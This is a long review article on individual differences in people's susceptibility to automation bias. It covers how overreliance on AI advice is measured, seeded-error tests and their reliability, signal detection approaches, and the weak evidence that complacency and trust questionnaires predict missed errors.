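# Individual differences in susceptibility to automation bias

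## What automation bias is and why people might differ in it

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated aid suggests, or to assume nothing is wrong when it gives no alert, instead of checking for oneself. Much of the early research was on pilots and their cockpit computers. The same problem now arises wherever a person approves an AI system's output, including in hospitals, courts and public offices. People differ in whether they catch a wrong recommendation, and employers would like to know in advance who will.

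Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes one such case, told by Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The protocol called for fast treatment, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids. Hart examined the woman and saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, but Hart refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, which raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

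This is Hart's own account of an event some years ago, and the hospital would not comment on the case. Even if the account is accurate, it doesn't show why the two nurses differed. Hart may be more inclined to question machines, but Hart had also just examined the patient, while the charge nurse was following a protocol that required staff to act on the flag. Each nurse might have responded differently in the other's position.

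The claim that people differ in how readily they accept wrong advice is separate from the claim that traits such as age, personality or thinking style predict the difference. Two reviewers could differ consistently for years even if no questionnaire could tell them apart.

### The errors and the attitudes behind them

*Automation*, Skitka's report on research for NASA, describes two kinds of mistake. People make a commission error when they follow a wrong automated directive without verifying it, or despite other information that contradicts it. For example, a radiologist might order a biopsy because the software marked a spot, even though last year's scan shows the same harmless scar. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because an automated aid failed to detect it, as when a radiologist passes a scan with a visible tumour because the software marked nothing.

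Complacency means monitoring an automated system less often than the situation calls for, as when a radiologist stops opening the scans that the software has left unmarked. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, note that most definitions also require the poor monitoring to cause a failure. This is a problem because an operator who never checks the system would count as vigilant if no fault happened to occur. Some researchers therefore compare how often a person checks the system with how often they should, whether or not a failure results.

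Researchers disagree about how complacency relates to automation bias. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), the most influential account, treats the two as overlapping effects of how people direct their attention. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that automation bias, which earlier writers had seen as a decision-making shortcut, also depends on similar lapses of attention. They found both effects in novices and experts. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

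Experts and novices both show automation bias, but not necessarily to the same degree. An expert group could make half as many errors as a novice group and still show the bias. Parasuraman and Manzey's model also leaves room for personal differences. In it, complacency and bias result from an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation, so a trait might matter a good deal under one workload and hardly at all under another.

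In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) use the terms complacency and bias interchangeably, but report that other researchers put more weight on the separate causes of the two. The distinction is worth keeping when judging individuals, because a reviewer can open every scan and still defer to the software on each one.

Trust and reliance also need separating. Trust is an attitude towards the aid, roughly the belief that it will help one reach one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. Reliance is what the person does with the output. A radiologist who thinks that the software rarely misses a tumour trusts it; one who signs the report without opening the images relies on it. (Some authors use "reliance" only for accepting an aid's silence and "compliance" for acting on its alarms. The broader sense covers both.)

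How much people say they trust an automated system is an uncertain guide to whether they will rely on it. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, reviewed research in which some people reported high trust in a system but chose to work by hand, while others reported little trust but relied on a poor system anyway, particularly when they were busy. A trust questionnaire is therefore at best an indirect measure of the behaviour an employer cares about.

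Overreliance is accepting an automated aid's output when it is wrong. Underreliance is the opposite mistake, as when a radiologist who once saw the software make an error dismisses its mark on a real tumour. Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, call overreliance "misuse" and observe that large individual differences make it hard to predict how people will use automation.

### When accepting advice is sensible

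Usually accepting a good aid's advice is not in itself a bias, because most of that advice is right. Suppose an aid picks the correct one of two answers in 95 cases out of 100, a reviewer working alone manages 85, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree in about 18 or 19 cases, with the aid right in about 14 of those and the reviewer in about 4. A reviewer who overruled the aid at every disagreement would end up with 85 correct answers instead of the 95 they would get by always accepting its advice.

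A reviewer who merely disagrees with an accurate aid therefore has little reason to overrule it. The reviewer also needs information specific to the case, such as the catheter. Merritt and colleagues point out that it can also be reasonable to check an accurate system less often when other work is waiting.

Susceptibility to automation bias has to mean accepting *wrong* advice. When an automated aid is usually right, a person who accepts all its advice and a person who accepts only its correct advice will behave almost identically, differing only in the few cases where the aid fails. Researchers often have to plant such failures to see the difference. A low rate of accepting wrong advice also doesn't show good judgment if the person rejects good advice just as often.

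### Four steps to catching an error

Between a wrong recommendation and a caught error lie four steps, and a personal characteristic could plausibly act at any of them.

1. *Noticing a reason to check.* Something has to strike the reviewer as off, or the reviewer has to know that the aid does badly on cases of this type. Attention could matter here, and so could working memory capacity, which is how much a person can hold and process in mind at once. Complacency potential, a self-reported general tendency to under-monitor automation, belongs here as well. Experience may help by making an oddity stand out.

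2. *Being willing to check.* Checking costs time and effort, and people tend to spare themselves both. A person high in need for cognition, who seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking, might check more. A person with a strong propensity to trust technology, meaning a stable readiness to trust machines before knowing a particular one, might check less.

3. *Having the knowledge to check.* Hart had to know what a dialysis catheter implies about fluids. Expertise in the subject is the obvious candidate. AI literacy, or knowledge of how AI works and fails, is another. So is cognitive reflection, which researchers measure with problems whose obvious first answer is wrong; wrong advice that looks right poses much the same kind of problem.

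4. *Being confident enough to overrule.* A reviewer may see the error and still give way. Self-confidence could decide the matter, as could personality and cultural habits of deference to authority or to machines.

Age may matter in more than one way. Older reviewers may have more experience to draw on when checking but less working memory to help them notice problems, and the two effects could cancel out. All these pairings are hypotheses, and the evidence is against some of them.

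A reviewer must get through all four steps to catch an error, so the chances multiply. If the reviewer has an 80% chance of getting through each step after completing the earlier ones, the chance of catching the error is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. A trait that halves the failures at one step, raising the chance there to 90%, raises the overall chance by only about five percentage points, to 46%.

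When someone accepts an automated system's error, the error alone doesn't show which step failed. In October 2025, an AI system that scans school cameras for weapons mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County. According to the official statement, which appears in East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun*, the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and three safety officials reviewed and cancelled it within two minutes. The principal still reported the alert to the school's police officer at 7:17, and police arrived six minutes later. The statement doesn't explain why the principal called. The principal may have missed the cancellation, or may have seen it and decided that calling was safer than not calling. A test that detects one of these failings might miss the other.

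Strictly defined, automation bias is accepting an aid's output instead of checking it. The usual score is the share of wrong-advice cases in which a person gives the aid's answer. This also counts cases in which a reviewer checks carefully but accepts the advice because they lack the knowledge to see the fault. A trait can therefore predict the score simply because it is associated with being good at the task.

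### Who needs to predict it

People who assign reviewers have the most direct need to know who is prone to automation bias. Examples are a hospital manager deciding who will read scans that software has already sorted, and an agency head deciding who will confirm an automated match. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) argue in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that the bias erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. If so, a reviewer who is highly prone to it is a safeguard mostly in appearance.

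The EU's AI Act will soon require human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring and policing. Under *Article 14* (European Commission), the people who oversee such a system must be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name, and to disregard or override the system's output. *Article 26* (European Commission) requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. According to the European Parliament research service's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in an annex to the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

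Neither article gives a way to identify who is prone to the bias. Competence, training and authority affect whether a person knows enough to check an automated system's output and is able to overrule it. They have less to do with whether the person notices a reason to check, or makes the effort.

If employers could predict who is susceptible to automation bias, they could use the prediction to choose reviewers or to decide whose work needs a second check. Otherwise, they would have to watch how candidates handle wrong advice, or arrange the work so that it matters less who does it. The AI Act takes the latter approach for remote biometric identification, which matches people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. It requires at least two people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control. Relying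 on a bad predictor excludes people who would have done the job well and gives employers false confidence in those they select.

### Correlation and variance explained

Researchers usually report the link between a trait and a behaviour as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together in a perfect straight-line relationship, −1 means that one falls in the same way as the other rises, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the variance explained, which is the share of the differences between people in one measure that goes along with differences in the other. A correlation of 0.2 explains 4% of the variance, and a correlation of 0.5 explains 25%. "Explains" is used here in a statistical sense and doesn't imply that one thing causes the other.

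Merritt and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 in size between one of their questionnaire scales, on attitudes to monitoring, and how often people expected to monitor automation in imagined situations. Squaring the correlation shows that the scale explained about 18% of the differences in people's expectations, which is a lot for a short questionnaire. But both measures were self-reports, which may correlate much more strongly with each other than with actual behavior.

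Suppose reviewers accept wrong advice 40% of the time on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from that average) of 20 percentage points. A manager who knows nothing about the individual reviewers would guess 40% for everyone and typically be off by 20 points. If the manager had a test that correlated at 0.2 with how often reviewers accept wrong advice, the typical error would fall to 19.6 points. With a correlation of 0.42, it would fall to about 18.

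A test is slightly more useful for choosing a group than for estimating one person's rate. Suppose test scores and susceptibility both follow a bell curve, and the manager keeps the half of the candidates who score as less susceptible. If the correlation between the two is 0.2, about 56 in 100 of those kept will actually belong to the less susceptible half, compared with 50 if the manager chose at random. At a correlation of 0.42, the figure is about 64. An improvement of six in 100 might justify a cheap test for an organisation that picks hundreds of reviewers, but it is a poor basis for deciding about any one of them.

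## Measuring how readily a person accepts wrong advice

To judge whether something predicts automation bias, researchers must first measure the behaviour itself. They usually give a person advice that includes some deliberately wrong recommendations, called seeded errors, and count how many the person accepts.

A hospital could test a radiologist with 100 old scans for which later biopsies settled the diagnosis. The radiologist reads them all first without help and then, some weeks later, with the software's marks, 30 of which the hospital has deliberately made wrong. The hospital then calculates how often the radiologist followed the wrong marks, which is the overreliance rate, and separately how often the radiologist followed the right ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls following right advice "correct adherence", following wrong advice "detrimental adherence", rejecting wrong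 advice "corrective override", and rejecting right advice "detrimental override". To test for omission errors as well, the hospital would have to include scans with a tumour that the software leaves unmarked.

A quicker version collects the unaided answer to each case just before showing the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI at the right times, and 20 of them used this two-step design. But answering first can change how people respond to the advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024), people chose medicines for fictional sick aliens with an AI's help. Under time pressure, those who saw the recommendation straight away accepted 59% of the faulty ones, compared with 44% for those who had to answer first. Without time pressure,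 the gap was small enough to be chance. A radiologist who sees the software's marks first at work may therefore look less susceptible in a two-step test than they are in practice.

The order of the errors may matter too. Swaroop and colleagues made the first two recommendations correct because earlier research had found that early mistakes can lead people to distrust the aid.

### Telling bias from ignorance

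A person can give the same wrong answer as an aid without being influenced by it. On a task with two possible answers, a reviewer who gets 70% right alone will match about 30% of the aid's wrong recommendations without seeing them, as long as the errors planted in the aid's advice fall on cases of ordinary difficulty. A reviewer who gets 95% right will match about 5%.

Now suppose that, with the aid switched on, the weaker reviewer gives the aid's answer in 50% of the wrong-advice cases and the stronger one in 32%. Without the aid, the weaker reviewer would have been right in 70% of these cases and wrong in 30%, so the aid's influence accounts for only 20 of the 50 points. The stronger reviewer would have been right in 95%, so it accounts for 27 of the 32 points. Each reviewer therefore loses between 28% and 29% of their correct answers because of the aid, which makes them about equally easy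 to sway. The difference in their overreliance rates comes from how well they know the subject.

This is why many researchers count only the cases in which the person's first answer differed from the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the switch fraction, the share of these disagreements in which the person changes to the aid's answer. This measure excludes coincidental agreement but combines right and wrong advice, so a person who sensibly defers to an accurate aid gets a high score. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the rate at which a person follows right advice by the rate at which they follow wrong advice. However, people who differ greatly in how often they follow advice can have the same ratio. It is 1.2 both for someone who follows 96% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice and for someone who follows 24% and 20%.

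A narrower score, relative self-reliance, comes from Schemmer and colleagues. Of the cases in which a person's first answer was right and the advice was wrong, it is the share in which the person kept the right answer. Both reviewers above would score about 71%. Of the simple scores, this one comes closest to measuring bias. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) also uses it.

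Even so, lucky guesses can make a lack of knowledge look like susceptibility. If a reviewer knows the answer to 40% of two-answer cases and guesses the rest, 70% of their first answers will be right, but three in seven of those right answers will be guesses. It is reasonable to drop a guess when an accurate aid disagrees. A reviewer who knows 90% of the answers has few guesses to drop, and so will look more resistant. The tester can reduce the problem by asking people how sure they are before showing the advice, or by using only seeded errors that the person has shown they can spot.

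For numerical estimates, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a fraction of the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who values a house at £400,000, sees an AI's estimate of £500,000 and settles on £450,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that such figures measure reliance but don't show whether it was appropriate. Whether 0.5 is too high or too low depends on how good the aid is. Introzzi (2025), in *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration*, addressed this by calculating how much weight an ideal reasoner would have given each piece of advice. On average, the 82 people in that study gave the advice less weight than the ideal reasoner would have.

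### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, offers a way to separate being bad at recognising wrong advice from being too ready to accept advice of any kind. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, treat following right advice as a hit and following wrong advice as a false alarm. If H and F are the two rates, then

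- sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means the person follows wrong advice as often as right advice. The person leans towards accepting advice if c is negative and towards rejecting it if c is positive.

Two reviewers who both accept 40% of wrong recommendations can have very different values of d′ and c. If one also accepts 95% of right recommendations, that reviewer has a d′ of 1.90 and a c of −0.70, which means they are good at telling right recommendations from wrong ones and tend to accept them. If the other accepts only 45% of right recommendations, their d′ is 0.13 and their c is 0.19, which means they can barely tell the difference and lean slightly towards rejecting. Telling the second reviewer to be more sceptical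 would not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

Berger and colleagues applied the method to 10 datasets covering medical diagnosis, fake videos, misleading headlines and other tasks. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% if it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63. People were poor at recognising wrong advice, but also reluctant to change their minds, even though the AI was right in 77% of all cases. So people don't necessarily have a high overall tendency to accept advice, at least when they have already formed their own answer.

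The criterion isn't a pure measure of bias either, because people should lean further towards acceptance when the aid is more accurate. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares each person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same evidence. This comparison is also meant to avoid contradictions that the ordinary definition of overreliance can produce. For example, a person and an AI together may do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that the person accepts too little advice, even though most of the recorded mistakes come from accepting wrong advice.

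To illustrate their method, suppose a reviewer and an aid disagree on 100 two-answer cases, and the aid is right in 75. The reviewer accepts 50 of the 75 right recommendations and 10 of the 25 wrong ones, and so gets 65 cases right. Suppose also that an ideal decision-maker, using the evidence in each case, would accept 80 recommendations and get 89 cases right. If limited to accepting 60, it would get 73 right. The reviewer has then lost 16 correct answers by accepting advice too rarely and another eight by accepting it in the wrong cases. On this definition, the reviewer underrelies on the aid, even though an overreliance rate of 40% (10 of 25) looks like automation bias.

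The drawback is that someone has to work out what an ideal decision-maker would do, which is much easier for an artificial task than for a stack of scans. With enough data, statistical models can separate some of the factors involved. Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, fitted a model to data from 667 people, accounting for the difficulty of each task, and found that the ability to work well with an AI was distinct from the ability to solve problems alone. However, their model covers successful collaboration in general, not the acceptance of wrong advice.

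The most informative simple scores for judging one reviewer are probably how often they abandon a right answer for wrong advice and how often they accept right advice after a wrong first answer. Most of the evidence on what predicts susceptibility uses cruder scores, which mix susceptibility with skill at the task.

### How many seeded errors a test needs

Chance affects every score. A radiologist who accepts half of all wrong marks in the long run could easily accept one or three of the four wrong marks in a particular test. These chance swings matter more when the real differences between people are small. Measurement reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects those real differences.

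Suppose that people's true overreliance rates average 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The variance of the true rates, which is the square of the standard deviation, is 0.04. For a person with true rate p who faces n seeded errors, the chance variance in the score is p(1 − p)/n. Averaging p(1 − p) over everyone gives 0.50 − (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.21. The reliability is therefore

0.04 / (0.04 + 0.21/n)

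With four seeded errors, the reliability comes to about 0.43, so more than half of the variation in the scores is noise. It rises to 0.66 with 10 errors and 0.85 with 30. Reaching 0.80 takes 21 errors.

Suppose one person accepts 30% of wrong advice in the long run and another accepts 70%. In a test with four seeded errors, the second person accepts no more of them than the first about one time in five. With 10 errors this happens about one time in 20, and with 30 it almost never happens.

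These figures depend on how much people really differ:

| Seeded errors | True rates vary little (SD 0.1) | SD 0.2 | True rates vary a lot (SD 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.94 |

A standard deviation of 0.2 looks reasonable and may even be low. The standard errors in Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment imply that the observed rates had a standard deviation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 among people who received the same kind of help. Some of that variation is due to chance, but removing the chance variation leaves a standard deviation of about 0.2 or more.

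Many experiments give each person only a few chances to accept wrong advice. In one that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, each participant judged 20 hotel reviews with an AI that was right 87% of the time, so each saw two or three wrong recommendations. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) gave people 30 problems and an aid that was 71% or 64% accurate, which made about 9 or 11 wrong recommendations per person. Its overreliance score counts people who switched to a wrong answer, which can happen only if they first disagreed with the aid, so even fewer of those recommendations are usable.

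Noise in individual scores averages out across a large group, so an experiment can still compare two interfaces, but the same noise makes the data less reliable for ranking individuals. Noise also weakens any correlation between the score and a trait, and it makes the worst scorers on one test look better on the next even if they haven't changed.

If the software is right 95% of the time, a radiologist would have to read 600 scans to encounter 30 errors, compared with 100 scans at 70% accuracy. To keep tests short, testers therefore tend to make the software less accurate than any a hospital would buy, and people who keep running into mistakes may become warier than they would be at work.

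### Whether the behaviour lasts

Even a precise score is of little use if the person would score very differently on another day. Swaroop and colleagues have some of the most direct evidence that overreliance persists within a person, though it covers only about 20 minutes.

Each puzzle listed an alien's symptoms and a set of rules, and the participant had to pick the best medicine. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Counting an inferior medicine as half right gives the AI an accuracy of 0.70. Overreliance meant giving the AI's answer when it was wrong or inferior. In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute shifts, with countdown timers on the screen in every other shift. In the second, 316 people worked for a single 20-minute block, either with timers throughout or with none.

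Swaroop and colleagues divided the people who had received AI help into two equal groups, overreliers and the rest, and checked whether a person's group in the first half of the session predicted their group in the second half. It did in the first experiment (χ² = 16.28, 93 people) and in the second experiment, both without timers (χ² = 19.6, 130 people) and with them (χ² = 16.1, 136 people), with p < 0.0001 each time. These results correspond to roughly 67% to 71% of people landing in the same group twice, compared with 50% by chance.

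The true consistency is probably higher. At the speeds people worked in the second experiment, they would have received only about three to six faulty recommendations in each half. With so few, even perfectly consistent people would often change groups.

It is less clear what stayed consistent. People who are good at logic puzzles will catch more wrong medicines in both halves, whatever they think of AI, and participants could differ in this skill even though all of them were new to the task. Overreliers also answered faster on average, which could mean that they trusted the AI more or that they made less effort. Each person in the second experiment had the same kind of help throughout, so if Swaroop and colleagues used one cutoff to divide the groups across all kinds of help, some of the consistency would come from the kind of help and not from the person.

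People may also behave less consistently when conditions change. In the first experiment, people whose first shift had timers tended to stay in the same group for the remaining three shifts (χ² = 7.47, 59 people). For people whose first shift had no timers, their initial group did not predict their later group (χ² = 0.22, 41 people). The second sample is small, but the result suggests that reviewers tested in a quiet room may not behave the same way on a busy ward.

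Before starting the second experiment's puzzles, participants answered questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and on need for cognition. Their answers predicted overreliance only marginally, and none of the results was statistically significant. Swaroop and colleagues learned more from watching people work for ten minutes than from the questionnaires, although the questionnaires were very brief and a longer set might have predicted overreliance better.

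There is much weaker evidence that the behaviour carries over to other aids, other tasks or later weeks. Introzzi had about 40 people estimate house prices with advice from Google's Gemini model, shown either with the house or after they had made a first estimate. In the two formats, one group's final estimates were on average £28,000 and £33,000 away from Gemini's, while the rest were about £80,000 and £85,000 away. Introzzi formed the groups from these same distances, so a gap between them was bound to appear even without a stable difference between people. Gemini was also better at the task than most participants, so staying close to its figure was usually wise.

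Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, studied conditions closer to everyday use of AI. They had 77 people do three tasks with a chatbot: ranking items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarising a scientific article and planning a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's answers contained planted errors, 11 for the article and 20 for the trip, and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to stand by these errors if challenged. Software recorded every click, scroll and paste.

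Several habits were associated with keeping the chatbot's errors. In the trip task, people who overrelied heavily pasted text five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left it unedited. People who overrelied less pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes corrected what they had pasted. They also tended to read the task carefully before turning to the chatbot. In the ranking task, some people who overrelied heavily paused and asked the chatbot a sceptical question, but then accepted its defence of the error.

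Signs like these could help fill a gap in outcome scores, because a log can show whether a person checked the chatbot's output at all. They are still far from being a test, however. Liu and colleagues say that they had too little data to build a predictive model, and that a tight time limit, low motivation or a lack of knowledge could produce the same habits. Most of the patterns also appeared in only one of the three tasks, so frequent pasting might indicate overreliance in trip planning but not in summarising. Since the same people did all three tasks and the dataset is public, other researchers could check whether those who kept the chatbot's errors in the summary also kept them in the itinerary.

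## Using questionnaires on complacency and trust in technology

Testing people with seeded errors can take hours of working time, whereas a questionnaire takes five minutes. If people's stated attitudes to machines predicted who would miss a machine's errors, few employers would need any other test.

Psychologists have been writing such questionnaires since the early 1990s. They judge a questionnaire partly by its internal consistency, or how closely a person's answers to its different items agree. They usually measure this with Cronbach's alpha, an estimate of reliability, and generally want at least 0.7 for a new scale and 0.8 for an established one. They also use factor analysis to find groups of items, called factors, that people tend to answer alike. A scale can pass both checks and still be useless for choosing reviewers, because people can hold a consistent attitude that has little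 bearing on what they do.

### The 1993 complacency scale

Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, introduced the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, which most later research on complacency potential has used. In their account, a pilot who is overconfident in automation has only a potential for complacency, which may lead to poor monitoring when combined with another condition, such as a heavy workload, fatigue or unfamiliar equipment.

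The questionnaire began as 100 statements, based partly on pilots' incident reports, from which four readers who knew the subject picked 20. Sixteen of these count towards the score, and the other four are fillers to check that people answer carefully. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5, so totals run from 16 to 80. One item is "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller." Others concern CT scans, library card catalogues and recording a television programme on a VCR.

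The answers of 139 students formed five factors: general attitudes to automation, confidence, reliance, trust and safety. Singh and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.90 for the whole scale and between 0.82 and 0.97 for the factors. Three months later, 44 of the students filled in the questionnaire again, and their two sets of scores correlated at 0.87. This stability makes the scale more promising as a predictor, since an attitude that changed from month to month couldn't predict much.

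The alphas, however, are inconsistent with the factor analysis in the same paper. If a scale has k items and its largest factor has an eigenvalue of λ (a measure of how much of the variation that factor accounts for), alpha can't be higher than

k/(k − 1) × (1 − 1/λ)

Here k is 16 and λ is 3.05, which gives a ceiling of about 0.72. Merritt and colleagues later gave 475 people the 12 items that the 1993 paper lists and got an alpha of 0.74, much nearer to that ceiling than to 0.90. The confidence items alone had an alpha of 0.71, but those for reliance, trust and safety had alphas of 0.34 to 0.39, so more than half the variation in those three scores is noise.

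The factors also fit the data poorly. Researchers usually look for a comparative fit index of at least 0.90, but a model with the four factors that Merritt and colleagues could test scored 0.71, and a model that treated all the items as measuring one thing scored 0.76. Some researchers have analysed the factors separately and others have added all the items into a total, but neither practice has much support in these data.

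The wording of the items is also a problem. Someone who agrees that CT scans give very reliable diagnoses gets a higher complacency score, but may simply know a lot about CT scans.

### The revised scale

Merritt and colleagues wrote a replacement for the 1993 questionnaire because its items are mostly about trusting particular devices, whereas later research treats complacency as a failure to monitor. Their ten statements name no specific technology, and many describe someone with a lot to do. The team recruited 500 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and dropped 25 whose answers looked careless or extreme.

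They looked for factors in one half of the sample and then checked the result on the other half. The ten items split into two groups of five:

- *Alleviating Workload* is about handing work over, as in "Automation should be used to ease people's workload." Its alpha was 0.84.
- *Monitoring* is about whether automation needs watching, as in "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time." Its alpha was 0.77.

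Scores on the two correlated at only 0.14, and Merritt and colleagues recommend treating them as separate scales. People who gladly delegate to a machine are apparently not much more likely than others to think it can be left unmonitored.

To test whether either scale predicted anything, the same people were asked to imagine being very busy. They rated how often they would monitor automation in five situations, including riding in a self-driving car and flying a full passenger jet on autopilot, from 1 (never) to 5 (constantly). The Monitoring scale had a statistically significant correlation with these ratings (−0.38). The correlations for Alleviating Workload (−0.07) and the 1993 scale (−0.08) were not significant.

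The negative correlation is easy to misread. Merritt and colleagues call the outcome "complacency", but a high score means *more* monitoring. On the Monitoring scale, a high score means that the person sees little need to monitor. The correlation therefore means that people who saw little need for monitoring expected to do less of it, as one would hope. The paper's results section wrongly describes people with high Monitoring scores as less complacent, although its discussion section has it right. A manager who went by the scale's name and hired the people with the highest Monitoring scores would get those least inclined to monitor.

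The paper's abstract gives the correlation as −0.42, but that figure is a regression weight, the predicted change in the outcome for each one-point rise on the scale. The correlation is −0.38, so the scale explains about 14% of the variation in expected monitoring, not the 18% that −0.42 would imply.

A regression on the 1993 scale alone had an adjusted R² of 0.01, so it explained about 1% of the variance after adjusting for the number of predictors. Adding the two new scales raised this to 0.14, and nearly all of the increase came from Monitoring. When Merritt and colleagues added the new scales to five older measures of trust, expectations, complacency and liking for multitasking, adjusted R² rose from 0.06 to 0.16. The Monitoring scale therefore measures something that the older questionnaires miss.

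It is less clear whether the questionnaire reflects how people behave. In one Monitoring item, people say whether they are likely to watch automation carefully even when they have a lot to do. In the outcome measure, they imagine having a lot to do and say how often they would watch a self-driving car. These questions are almost the same, so some correlation was bound to appear. Merritt and colleagues say that tracking people's eyes or timing how long they take to notice a failure would give much stronger evidence.

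Job applicants might also answer less frankly than anonymous website workers did. Anyone applying for a job checking an AI system's output can guess that the employer doesn't want applicants to say monitoring is a waste of time.

### Trust, expectations and affinity for technology

The scale for propensity to trust machines has six items, including "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to." In Merritt and colleagues' sample it had an alpha of 0.89, and the items fitted a single factor well. It is clearly better than the 1993 scale on these technical measures. In 2008 Merritt and Ilgen distinguished this propensity from the trust people build through experience with a particular machine.

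Its correlation with expected monitoring was only −0.15, which explains about 2% of the variance. This may be partly because trusting a machine until there is a reason not to, as in the sample item, is sensible when the aid is accurate. Reviewers who would notice a reason for distrust can therefore agree with the item as readily as those who wouldn't.

The perfect automation schema is the belief that automation performs flawlessly. Its questionnaire has one scale for high expectations ("Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions") and another for all-or-none thinking ("If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken"). The alphas were 0.69 and 0.64 even after Merritt and colleagues dropped the reverse-worded items, which had performed badly, and the two-part structure fitted the data poorly. The scales correlated at 0.60, compared with 0.05 and 0.38 in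 two earlier samples, so it is uncertain whether they measure separate beliefs.

High expectations correlated with expected monitoring at −0.25, the strongest result among the older scales. All-or-none thinking may be more relevant to underreliance, since in earlier research it predicted how much people's trust fell after automation made an error.

Affinity for technology interaction is the tendency to seek out technical systems and engage with them closely. It could raise or lower susceptibility to automation bias, because an enthusiast may think too highly of an AI system or may have spent enough time with such systems to learn where they fail.

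### Whether the scores predict missed errors

Much of the behavioural evidence on the 1993 scale comes from a flight simulation that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) used to study complacency. Participants keep a marker on a target and manage the fuel by hand while an automated system detects and corrects engine malfunctions. They also have to catch any malfunctions the system misses. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002) reports that for some participants the automation corrected a constant share of the malfunctions, either 56.25% or 87.5%, while for others it switched between the two rates every ten minutes. Participants missed more of the automation's failures when its accuracy was constant, whether high or low. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently.

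In *Individual Differences in Monitoring Failures of Automation* (1993), Singh and colleagues gave a version of this task and the complacency scale to 24 people who were not pilots. Among those with high complacency scores, the correlation between the score and the share of failures detected was −0.42. If the high scorers were half of the sample, this correlation was calculated from only 12 people, and its 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.80 to 0.20. That range includes anything from a very strong relationship in the expected direction to a weak one in the opposite direction.

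A NASA experiment with 40 people produced a clearer result. The researchers divided participants into high and low scorers on the 1993 scale and had them work with automation of constant or varying accuracy (Prinzel, 2002, *Research on Hazardous States of Awareness and Physiological Factors in Aerospace Operations*). High scorers who worked with constant-accuracy automation were significantly worse at detecting failures than the other three groups, which did about equally well. This fits the original theory that a complacent attitude does harm only in certain conditions.

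But the high scorers also did worse at the tracking task, which they performed by hand. Their average tracking error was 30.15, compared with 15.98 for low scorers. If they had been neglecting the automation to concentrate on their manual work, they should have tracked at least as well as other people. Doing badly at both looks more like a general difficulty with handling several tasks at once.

Other results from the experiment support that reading. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reports that complacency scores correlated at 0.71 with a questionnaire on everyday lapses, such as failing to notice signposts, and at 0.60 with proneness to boredom. The first correlation means that the complacency scale shared half its variance with a measure of absent-mindedness unrelated to machines. The scale may therefore have predicted missed failures because it identified inattentive people, and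 a direct test of attention might predict them better. These effects are also surprisingly large for a questionnaire about cash machines and video recorders, and large effects in small samples often shrink when studies are repeated.

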